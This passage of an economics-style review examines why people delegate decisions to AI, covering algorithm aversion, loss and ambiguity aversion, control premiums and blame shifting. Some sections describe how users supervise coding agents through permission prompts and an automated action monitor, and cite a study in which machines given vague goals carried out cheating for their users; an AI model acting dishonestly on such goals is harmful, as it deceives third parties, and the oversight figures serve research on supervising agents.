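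If the pattern does hold outside the laboratory, it does the most damage where errors are worst. Imagine 1,000 firms that each have one service to assign, with the success rates from the experiment. If 49% of them choose human experts, as students did for the grave services, about 49 more services fail than if all had chosen the algorithm, and those failures are missed diagnoses, crashes and wrongful convictions. At the 29% found for the trivial services, there are about 29 extra failures, which are dull dates and wet clothes. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the businessperson's reluctance to use the algorithm would mainly harm customers.

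A larger advantage for the algorithm might overcome the reluctance. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) asked 211 UK adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income with either an algorithm or a human expert. When the promised return was 21% with the algorithm and 3% with the expert, the average preference was 6.2 on a scale where 7 meant "definitely the algorithm". When the promised returns were equal, participants leaned slightly towards the expert. Having the final say also mattered, but far less than the return. The choice was hypothetical, and they did not compare large investments with small ones, so the result shows only that people can readily choose an algorithm for a serious decision when the promised return is much higher.

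### Reading and deleting

In practice, what people delegate does not always depend on the stakes. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, built a website for managing posts and user accounts and gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks to do on it. Fifty of them had an AI assistant that could carry out any of the tasks on request. Half of those fifty could use it as they liked, and the other half were told to rely on it as much as possible.

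People used the assistant about as much for deleting records as for reading them, although an error in deleting could do more harm. They sent it an average of 0.386 messages per deleting task and 0.391 per reading task, compared with 0.354 for creating records and 0.250 for updating them. The differences between the four kinds of task were not statistically significant.

Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They counted messages, so they could not distinguish a careful request to delete one particular post from a careless one. All the students did the tasks in the same order, with the updating tasks earliest on average and the reading tasks latest, so familiarity with the assistant may have affected the figures. The website was also built for the experiment, so deleting the wrong post probably harmed nobody, and even a risk-averse student would have had no reason to avoid it.

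Differences between individuals were much larger, accounting for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Some students told to rely on it hardly did. Dizon and colleagues suggest that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but they measured neither trust nor attitudes to risk. Differences in risk aversion or a preference for clicking over typing could produce the same pattern.

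### What users of coding agents do

Companies that run AI agents can observe how people delegate when real work is at stake. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve each action, but users could turn these requests off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

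Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. People probably don't become less risk-averse over 750 coding sessions, so growing trust is a better explanation for the shift. But some of the shift may be due to selection, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it early.

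Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share may be low partly because almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually undo a change. The data also exclude the work that people kept, so they can't show whether people were less likely to hand over irreversible work. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is partly that long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one.

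People who have the right to approve an action may not check it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

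The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, a program that checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The program blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, so later figures on how often the agent acts without approval will be weaker evidence of what users choose.

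The students who used OpenClaw strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions, with an average of 4.60 out of 5. The testers had that power but mostly failed to use it. A student had only one email to worry about, while a tester had a long series of requests, nearly all routine. Even so, the comparison suggests that people who say they want control won't necessarily supervise carefully.

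Users of Claude Code pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. In about 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. People who showed more expertise in the task also delegated more at a time. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

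None of these records includes users' estimates of the agent's error rate, so they can't show whether people kept the larger decisions because of risk aversion, distrust or the consequences of errors. They do suggest when an agent should ask for approval. If a booking agent asks the traveller to approve every page it opens, she may well approve the payment out of habit. She is more likely to notice a wrong date if the agent asks only once, before paying, and shows her the date and price.

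## Loss aversion, ambiguity aversion and tolerance of error

Someone who won't let an AI do a job because it might make a mistake may care more about being exactly right than about avoiding large errors, dread losing money she already has, or dislike not knowing how often the AI fails. People often call her risk-averse in each case, but these attitudes can lead to opposite choices about the same AI.

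### Tolerance of error

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which each further unit of forecasting error bothered people less than the one before. They call this "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error". For example, a forecast that is off by two degrees seems clearly worse than a perfect one, but a forecast that is off by 12 doesn't seem much worse than one that is off by 10. When average performance was equal, people also preferred the method with the more variable results, which in practice is often human judgement.

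Suppose a person's displeasure with a forecast is the square root of its error. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 16 the other half, so the average error is 8. An AI is always off by 7. The average displeasure is

human: 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √16 = 2

AI: √7 ≈ 2.65.

She prefers the human, who is less accurate on average and far more variable. She would switch to the AI only if its constant error fell below 4, half the human's average.

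A person who chooses a human over an AI that does better on average, because the human might be exactly right and the AI never is, is risk-seeking over errors. She accepts a worse average in exchange for more variation. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that people reject AI because its results are too risky.

According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bharti worked, participants in one experiment offered more money for a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than for models that matched it in average accuracy and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They became less likely to choose the algorithm as the outcomes became harder to predict. This happened even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average,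 because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

The square-root rule shows why unpredictability might have this effect. Suppose that in a predictable domain the algorithm makes no error and the person is off by 16, which gives displeasure scores of 0 and 4. In a less predictable domain, both errors are larger by 9, so the scores are 3 and 5. The algorithm is still 16 units more accurate, but the difference in displeasure has halved from 4 to 2. Someone who gets enjoyment worth 3 from making her own forecasts would use the algorithm in the predictable domain but not in the other. A better algorithm can't solve this problem if the existing one is already as accurate as possible.

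Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the preference for variable results with real payments. In one experiment, 501 people spent 20 rounds predicting the output of a "number machine" and saw a statistical model's predictions beside their own. For half of them, the model was always off by one. For the other half, it was exactly right about half the time and off by two the rest. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine a bonus of $1 minus 10 cents for each unit of error. Both models paid 90 cents on average, but 51% of the people shown the variable model chose to use it, compared with 36% of those shown the steady one.

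Risk aversion over money predicts the opposite, since the steady model paid a certain 90 cents and the variable one paid either 80 cents or $1. Most people who rejected a model also lost money by doing so, because participants' own predictions in the practice rounds were off by 1.77 on average. Anyone who thought the steady model was broken because it was wrong 20 times in a row was already judging it by whether it was right rather than by how far off it was, since it was only ever off by one.

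Another of Dietvorst's results is less informative, although it looks stronger. Participants chose between a model that was exactly right in six trials out of nine and a model that minimised the average squared error, as statisticians' models usually do. The bonus scheme favoured the second model by about six cents, yet 87% chose the first. But the first model also had a lower average error, about 2.3 compared with 3.2, so someone who minded every unit of error equally would have preferred it too. The choice shows that people don't share the statistician's special dislike of large errors, but not that they are risk-seeking.

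People will also forgo a chance of a perfect prediction to avoid large errors. Dietvorst gave 504 people a choice between a model that was always off by one and a model that was perfect in two trials out of ten but off by four or eight in the rest. Average pay was the same for both, and 92% chose the steady model. The square-root rule also predicts this choice, because average displeasure is 1 for the steady model and about 1.9 for the other.

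Whether this attitude is a mistake depends on how much worse large errors are than small ones. Dietvorst asked roughly 250 people how happy a man would be after betting on the roll of a die. Nearly all the drop in happiness came between a correct guess and a guess that was off by one, which makes sense because a near miss still loses the bet. A flight that arrives a day after the wedding is about as useless as one that arrives three days after, so the traveller is right to want the agent with the best chance of getting the date exactly right. For a shop that forecasts demand, however, each extra unit of error leaves more goods unsold or more customers without them.

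*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a rival account of why people reject algorithms that make mistakes. In this account, people expect machines to be perfect, so they treat any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate, while they blame a human's error on circumstances. This may well explain why a mistake damages an algorithm's reputation more than a person's. It can't easily explain the preference for variable results, because Dietvorst also found that preference when people chose between two models, both of which made errors.

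All these experiments used simple models that predict numbers. An agent built on a language model can do excellent work on one task and fail badly on a similar one. If people judge the agent's work as they judge forecasts, their diminishing sensitivity to error would be a reason to use it. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think machine-learning algorithms are more capable of near-perfect forecasts because the algorithms can improve, but he had not studied the question.

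### Gains and losses

Loss aversion depends on a reference point, which is the result a person counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, cite an analysis of 607 estimates in which losses weighed on average about twice as much as gains of the same size.

Suppose the traveller gives losses exactly twice the weight of gains. She can book a flight herself or use one of two agents, and where two fares are possible they are equally likely:

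| Who books | Possible fares | Average fare | Value if she expects to pay 400 | Value if she expects to pay 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 380 or 420 | 400 | −10 | 100 |
| Volatile agent | 350 or 440 | 395 | −15 | 105 |
| Steady agent | 404 | 404 | −8 | 96 |

If she expects to pay 400, she likes the steady agent best and the volatile agent least, just as a risk-averse person might. If she expects to pay 500, every fare is a saving, so loss aversion has no effect. Her ranking then reverses, although the fares are the same. To predict her choice, a researcher therefore has to know what she expected to pay.

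In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) moved the reference point by changing how they paid participants, who could delegate a decision task to a human assistant or an AI. When good performance earned them money, participants strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had proved better at the task. When bad performance cost them money they already had, they delegated to humans and AI at similar rates. The pattern held across different levels of task complexity and payment sizes.

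*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* attributes the change to greater "situational awareness", which roughly means noticing and understanding what is going on. Someone who stands to lose money may look harder at the assistants' records and realise that the AI is better. But this explanation doesn't require her to weigh losses more heavily than gains when she chooses. A short quiz on those records might have had the same effect. To show that loss aversion itself is responsible, researchers could measure each person's loss aversion with separate gambles and check whether the most loss-averse people respond most to the threat of a loss.

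When the AI is better, people who cared only about money would have chosen the AI more often than the human, so choosing the two at similar rates is not the best outcome.

Bizer and colleagues found the opposite effect. They had 200 German students do a tedious coding task and then choose between an algorithm and a human expert to make an investment decision. Half the students were paid €5 in cash for the task and then risked losing €3 of it. The other half earned €2 and could gain another €3. In both groups, students had a 70% chance of ending up with €5 if they chose the algorithm and a 60% chance if they chose the expert; otherwise they ended up with €2. But 23% chose the expert when they faced a loss, compared with 9% when they faced a gain.

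Loss aversion can't explain this result, because it should have made people more willing to use the algorithm when they could lose money. The algorithm's expected gain was €0.30 higher than the expert's in the group that could gain money, and its expected loss was €0.30 lower in the group that could lose money. If losses count double, that smaller loss is worth as much as a €0.60 gain. Bizer and colleagues suggest that losses feel more serious, and that people are less willing to use algorithms when the consequences are serious. That may be right, but the groups also received different pay for the same coding task, which could have affected their mood or their sense of what they deserved.

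The two sets of results may be compatible. The students saw the exact odds, so paying closer attention could not have taught them anything about which option was better. Also, 91% of those facing a gain chose the algorithm, so there was little reluctance that the threat of a loss could remove. This could explain why the threat didn't help, but not why it made things worse.

Other experiments don't settle the matter. Bizer and colleagues describe a study by Lin and others (2023) in which people's trust in a computer's recommendations did not depend on whether they faced gains or losses, although their trust in human recommendations did. That study concerned advice, and people may treat an algorithm differently when they can't reject its answer.

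More reliance on AI isn't always an improvement. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) asked 400 Americans to search for the best of 576 possible combinations of settings on two dials. Participants did two searches alone and two with a simple AI that controlled one dial, and they decided when to stop. Some saw their results as points gained and others as points lost. Some participants, particularly those facing losses, trusted the AI too much and ended up with worse settings. So a company that fines staff for errors to get them to use an AI might discourage them from using it or make them trust it too much.

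### When the AI's accuracy is unknown

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person wins a prize if she draws the colour she bet on. Many people prefer the urn with known contents whichever colour they bet on.

No estimate of the unknown urn's contents can justify both preferences. Someone who avoids that urn when betting on red must think that fewer than half its balls are red. If she also avoids it when betting on black, she must think that fewer than half are black, but every ball is either red or black. She seems to dislike the missing information itself. This dislike is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion because the known urn is also risky.

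Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later proposed a rule that accounts for such choices. A person who follows it considers all the odds she finds plausible, judges each option by its worst case, and picks the option whose worst case is best.

Suppose the traveller knows that she gets 80% of bookings right, and an agent's accuracy could be anywhere between 70% and 95%. Under the worst-case rule, she treats the agent as 70% accurate and books the flight herself. If she considered every figure in the range equally likely, she would use the average of 82.5% and delegate. The worst-case rule is extreme, and a milder version gives some weight to the best case as well. If w is the weight on the worst case, she values the agent's accuracy at

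70w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 25w.

This is below 80 when w is above 0.6, so even a moderately pessimistic person would keep the job.

More information could change her mind. If the agent gets 85 out of 100 test bookings right, a conventional 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 78% to 92%. The worst case is still below 80%, so she keeps the job. If it gets 340 out of 400 right, the interval narrows to about 81.5% to 88.5%, and she should delegate. The agent's success rate is 85% in both tests, so more evidence can change an ambiguity-averse person's choice even if it doesn't change her best estimate.

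In practice, few people know their own accuracy this precisely. If the traveller's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 90%, her worst case is below the agent's, so she should delegate under the worst-case rule. Ambiguity aversion is a reason to avoid the AI only when people are less sure about its performance than about their own, or when they are overconfident about themselves.

There is little direct evidence on ambiguity aversion and delegation to AI. In *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, Schmidt and Biessmann measured 248 online workers' attitudes to risk and ambiguity by offering them a choice between a sure 25 cents and a gamble, whose odds were sometimes visible and sometimes partly hidden. The workers then labelled 50 film reviews as positive or negative. Some saw only the reviews, while others also saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Seeing the predictions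 shifted risk-averse workers' answers towards the AI's more than it shifted other workers' answers, which fits the earlier argument that risk aversion need not make people avoid AI. Attitudes to ambiguity made no significant difference.

This is weak evidence that ambiguity aversion doesn't matter. Some groups were small, with only 21 people who were ambiguity-averse but tolerant of risk. The workers also made the final decision on every label. Since they got no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's, an ambiguity-averse worker had no clear reason to favour her own judgement.

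TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems* reports a lottery experiment that comes closer to delegation. Most people let an algorithm choose for them when its rule was to maximise the expected payoff. Noticeably fewer did so when the algorithm used "modern decision science" to infer their preferences from their previous choices. Ambiguity aversion predicts this difference, since the second description is much vaguer. But the algorithms also had different aims, and some people may have wanted the highest average payoff. After winning nothing, people were more likely to abandon the vaguely described algorithm, but not the clearly described one. Perhaps they took an unlucky draw as evidence against a method they didn't understand.

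Low expectations can also look like ambiguity aversion. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports that people were much more likely to delegate when they believed more strongly that the AI would be correct. The link was strongest for grammar tasks and weaker for travel tasks and questions about images, where people delegated more often anyway. So someone who avoids an AI with no track record may just expect it to perform poorly. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* separates what people expect of an algorithm from how much they demand before they trust it. In an investment task, people who expected better returns from human-managed funds than from algorithm-managed ones relied less on the algorithms, but these expectations explained only about 18% of the variation between people. Ambiguity aversion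 could account for some of the rest by making people demand more of an algorithm they know little about.

A cleaner experiment would hold expected accuracy constant. Researchers could tell one group that an AI is right 82.5% of the time and another that its accuracy lies between 70% and 95%, with 82.5% as the best estimate. Two more groups would get the same descriptions of a human assistant. If people avoided both assistants when the accuracy was vague, ambiguity would be the likely cause. If they avoided only the vaguely described AI, they would also be averse to algorithms. Ambiguity can't fully explain people's reluctance to use AI, since some of Bizer and colleagues' students rejected the algorithm even though they knew the exact odds.

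### What each attitude predicts

Suppose the person and the AI have the same average performance, and she knows how accurate she is. Each attitude then predicts the following when nothing else affects her choice:

| Attitude | AI steadier than the person | AI more variable than the person | AI's record unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity to error | Keeps the job | Delegates | Delegates if she thinks the AI is more likely to be exactly right |
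| Loss aversion | Delegates if her own results could be either gains or losses | Keeps the job if the AI's results could be either gains or losses | No clear prediction |
| Ambiguity aversion | No effect if she knows the AI's record | No effect if she knows the AI's record | Keeps the job |

The predictions for steadiness assume that more variable performance gives the person with diminishing sensitivity a better chance of a near-perfect result. This was true in Dietvorst's number-machine experiment, but an AI can also be steady because it is nearly always right, in which case she would be glad to use it.

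One person can hold several of these attitudes at once. A traveller might like an agent's occasional brilliant finds, worry about paying more than she expected, and have little idea how often the agent gets things wrong. Longer test results would help only with the last. If she refuses a steady agent with a long record and a better average than her own, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are unlikely reasons. She may be hoping for a perfect booking or want to make the decision herself.

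## Keeping control and shifting blame

Wanting control makes people delegate less to an AI, while wanting to avoid blame can make them delegate more. Neither motive is a form of risk aversion, because both can affect the choice even when the person's results and the AI's are equally variable. For example, a traveller may know that an AI agent books flights more accurately than she does, and at least as consistently, but still book her own because she likes deciding for herself. If her sister is travelling on the same booking, she may prefer to use the agent because a mistake would then feel less like her fault.

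### Putting a price on control

Researchers can measure the control premium by how much better a delegate has to be before a person will hand over the decision. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) had 50 people choose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In the other, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time and could expect to win or lose £5 per choice, depending on the block.

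After some practice, participants could let a computer algorithm choose for them. Each time, they saw a different algorithm's success rate and its fee, which they paid only if it chose correctly. In the gains block, an algorithm that was right 80% of the time and charged nothing was worth £8 on average. Someone who cared only about money would have used any algorithm worth more than £5. The average participant was as likely to delegate as not when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a control premium of £3.15. In the losses block, the average participant reached that point only when the algorithm's expected loss was 82p, a premium of £4.18.

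Overconfidence explains some of this, because participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. Allowing for each person's estimate lowers the premiums to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. The difference between gains and losses was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that people hand over unpleasant decisions to avoid regret.

Risk aversion can't explain the premium for gains. An algorithm that was always right and charged £4 left the participant with a sure £6, which any risk-averse person prefers to an even chance of £10. Every algorithm worth over £5 on average gave a better than even chance of winning at most £10, so a risk-averse person should have used them all. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured risk and loss aversion with separate gambles, and neither significantly predicted who delegated. They suggest that ambiguity aversion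 may have contributed, but participants knew the algorithms' success rates and had to guess their own, so ambiguity aversion should have favoured delegating.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, control for attitudes to risk more directly. They gave 1,422 people ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting the top prize of one to find the prize at which each person liked both equally. They then asked how much each participant would pay to choose between the two instead of having someone else choose. Since participants valued the lotteries equally, any amount they would pay reflected the value they placed on making the choice themselves.

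On average, people would pay 5% of the lotteries' expected value to choose for themselves. About 54% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. The average was similar, at 5.6%, among the half of participants whose answers were most consistent, so imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain the result.

The premium in the shapes experiment was far larger, at 63% of the £5 that participants could expect to win by choosing for themselves. Some may have enjoyed the game or still hoped to find a pattern in the shapes. They may also have disliked algorithms, the only delegates on offer.

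### Distrust of AI or reluctance to delegate

Suppose someone will delegate to an AI only if it earns at least 3 more than she does on average, and to a human only if the human earns at least 4 more. She dislikes delegating, but she prefers the AI to the human. A researcher who offers her only the AI may wrongly conclude that she is averse to algorithms.

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Both measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent separately. Participants used both agents too little, even when they knew the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

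In an earlier paper, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) proposed measuring such reluctance in money by offering people a menu of payments for ceding control to an algorithm. For example, suppose a person is right 60% of the time and earns 10 for each correct answer, while the algorithm is right 75% of the time. She should let it answer if she earns more than 8 for each of its correct answers, because 0.75 × 8 = 0.6 × 10. If she accepts only 10 or more, she turns down an average of up to 7.5 to keep an average of 6, so her control premium is 1.5. In their experiment, information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to use it when ceding control was the costlier option, but they still used it too little.

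People also underuse human agents who perform better than they do, so underusing an AI does not show that they distrust AI. If people are reluctant to delegate in general, publishing an AI's accuracy will only partly overcome that reluctance, and leaving users some control may work better.

Some people do avoid AI specifically. Many of Filiz and colleagues' students, for example, chose human experts over a more successful algorithm. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers in ten situations, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred humans. But respondents were choosing who should decide in a described situation, not giving up a decision of their own. Someone might want judges to be human and still prefer to delegate her own forecasts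 to a program rather than a colleague.

People may particularly dislike having another person decide for them. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate with a coin toss, the average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half. A coin has no opinions and can't overrule anyone. If people see an AI similarly, this could help explain why Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants preferred it to a human. An AI that seems to have its own opinions might lose that advantage.

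### Keeping part of the decision

Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) find in *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control* that people's reluctance to give up control can disappear if they give up only half of it. Their working paper, *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship* (2024), describes the experiment. Students looked for the cheapest of four baskets of fruit and vegetables. Before solving each puzzle, they briefly saw it and a puzzle that an anonymous partner had already attempted, then estimated each person's chance of being right. A group of 62 then chose whether their own answer or the partner's would count. Another 60 chose between their own answer and a lottery that picked one of the two answers at random. A correct answer paid £5 and a wrong one nothing.

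| Alternative to one's own answer | Chose own answer | Would have done so to maximise expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's answer | 66% | 54% |
| Lottery between the two answers | 52% | 54% |

The lottery also halves the benefit of delegating, so it wouldn't obviously make people less reluctant to delegate. Suppose the partner is 10 percentage points more likely to be right. Switching to the partner's answer then gains a student 50p on average, and switching to the lottery gains her 25p. If full control is worth 60p to her and the lottery takes away half of it, she loses 60p by switching to the partner and 30p by switching to the lottery, so she should refuse both. Since the preference for control vanished under the lottery, the value of control doesn't seem to fall in proportion to a person's chance of deciding.

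Estache and colleagues think the published result shows that partial control can be enough. In their working paper, they also connect it to evidence that some people like to let chance decide. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The partners were also human, so the result might differ with an AI.

Even if it carried over, a lottery would win people over only by giving up much of the AI's benefit. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%, a coin toss between their answers is right 70% of the time, which is only half the improvement from always using the AI's answer. The person also has to do the work every time, so she saves no effort.

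A right to override the AI is more practical. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants were more likely to adopt a pricing algorithm when they could override its choices. The same desire for control may help explain why players preferred the Advisor in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games and why Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted bounded autonomy. But if users often override an AI that performs better than they do, they lose some of the benefit they adopted it for.

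### Escaping a hard choice

Many people are keen to give up control when a decision is morally difficult. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) report two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant faced a choice between two donations. The default was to spend $5 on a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative was to spend $7 on vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten.

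Participants could decide for themselves or delegate. The delegate was another participant for some and an AI they knew nothing about for others. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money. In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

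Most participants therefore made the decision themselves, but AI was the more popular delegate. Delegating to either one took no effort and spared participants from learning the outcome, so these advantages can't explain why AI was more popular. Financial risk aversion can't explain it either, because the choice had no effect on participants' own pay.

To test whether people were avoiding responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the donation hypothetical for some participants in the second experiment:

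| Delegate | Delegated a hypothetical decision | Delegated a real decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible than those who didn't, and the difference was larger with an AI. People who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more likely to delegate, so this difference alone doesn't show that delegating made them feel less responsible.

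Hüholt and Szech argue that people talk themselves into thinking that the AI is good at moral decisions. Giving a moral choice to a random stranger is hard to justify, because the stranger has no obvious claim to decide better. But few people know how well an AI would decide, so someone who wants to avoid the choice can take a favorable view of the AI and feel that delegating is responsible. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while 4% of those who delegated to a person said the same of that person. Those who delegated to a person were more likely to say openly that they wanted to hand over responsibility (44%, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI).

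Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI to imitate participants who made the decision themselves, so it had no special moral insight. They didn't tell the other participants about this training.

People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to delegate to it, so the comparison covers everyone in each group, including those who kept the decision. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral ability at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the difference probably came from the situation and not from prior opinions. The difference was small, however. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have been defending their choice. Facing a real decision could also have made people think harder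 about what an AI can do, without any wish to deceive themselves.

Avoiding responsibility can also make it easier to behave badly. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which 95% of people were honest when they did a task themselves. That fell to about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules, and to 12–16% when they only set it a goal. A vague goal lets someone benefit from cheating without asking for it. A company that wants honest results from its agents should therefore pay attention to the instructions its staff give them.

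### Whether other people blame the delegator less

A person who delegates may feel less guilty, but others may still blame her. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines*. They had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles and then decide whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a person for some and a machine for others, and the machine performed as well as the people in the room. The participants whose bonuses were at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened.

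After failures, the average reward was:

| Possible delegate | Decision-maker used own answer | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Machine | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Delegating to a machine significantly softened the response to a failure, while delegating to a person did not do so significantly. After successes, delegators received about as much as people who had used their own answers. Delegating to a machine therefore gave some protection from blame without reducing praise. But the evidence is weak, because the result for machines was only just significant, and Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether the 45-cent benefit of using a machine was larger than the 10-cent benefit of using a person.

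Participants didn't clearly take advantage of this leniency. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People delegated more if they thought they had made many errors or were more risk-averse.

Other studies suggest that it is hard to shift blame to machines. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that people hold a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when the human had a moderate amount of agency in a hacking case, participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. This suggests that people who let an AI act may be blamed less than people who take its advice and act themselves.

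In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when a decision-maker followed selfish advice, participants put slightly more of the responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. Their responsibility ratings did not match how they punished people. A similar gap between ratings and behaviour may explain why Feier and colleagues' results conflict with the responsibility ratings in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, since Feier and colleagues measured what people did with money. The traveller can't count on her sister to blame the agent, but may still feel less guilty herself.

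### Telling the motives apart

These experiments control for different motives:

| Study | Risk aversion | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Measured with separate gambles | Only the participant's own money at stake |
| Freundt and colleagues | Removed by using lotteries the person values equally | Only the participant's own money at stake |
| Estache and colleagues | Irrelevant, because every option pays £5 or nothing | Only the participant's own money at stake |
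| Hüholt and Szech | Participant's own pay not affected | Varied by making the decision real or hypothetical |
| Feier and colleagues | Measured with separate gambles | Measured through rewards and deductions |

Freundt and colleagues separate control from risk aversion most clearly, but they did not offer an AI as a delegate. Feier and colleagues examined both blame and risk aversion but did not measure how much participants valued control. None of the five studies separates all three motives (control, blame and risk aversion) in the same people.

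One experiment could do so by extending the earlier model of delegation. Let k be the person's control premium and b the value she places on the blame she avoids by delegating. If the motives simply add up, she should delegate when

AI's mean − her mean − (a/2) × (AI's variance − her variance) + b > k.

The researcher would first give the participant an AI whose variance matches her own, keep her choice private, and let the results affect only her pay. The risk term and b are then both zero, so if she delegates only when the AI earns at least 3 more than she does, k is 3. Next, the researcher would make the results affect someone else, who can see who decided and adjust the participant's pay. If she now requires an advantage of only 1, b is 2. Finally, the researcher would return to the private version and raise the AI's variance by 400. If the advantage the participant requires rises from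 3 to 6, then (a/2) × 400 = 3, so a is 0.015.

The last step assumes that the control premium stays the same when the AI becomes riskier. It may not, because Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* finds that the value people place on deciding depends on the risk and the size of the stakes. The researcher could check this by also raising the variance of a lottery that pays the person without anyone making a decision. If she also demands an extra payment of 3 for that lottery, risk aversion is enough to explain the change. Repeating the private version with a human delegate would show how much of the original premium of 3 was specific to AI.

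## Judging when the AI is the better performer

The experiment just described works only if the person knows how well she and the AI perform. Outside a laboratory she has to estimate both, and an overall average for each isn't enough. Suppose the traveller books 95% of domestic trips and 60% of trips abroad correctly, while the agent books 80% and 85% correctly. If she books equal numbers of each, delegating everything gives 82.5% correct bookings, while delegating only the trips abroad gives 90%. To find that split, she needs to estimate her own chance of being right and the agent's for each kind of trip.

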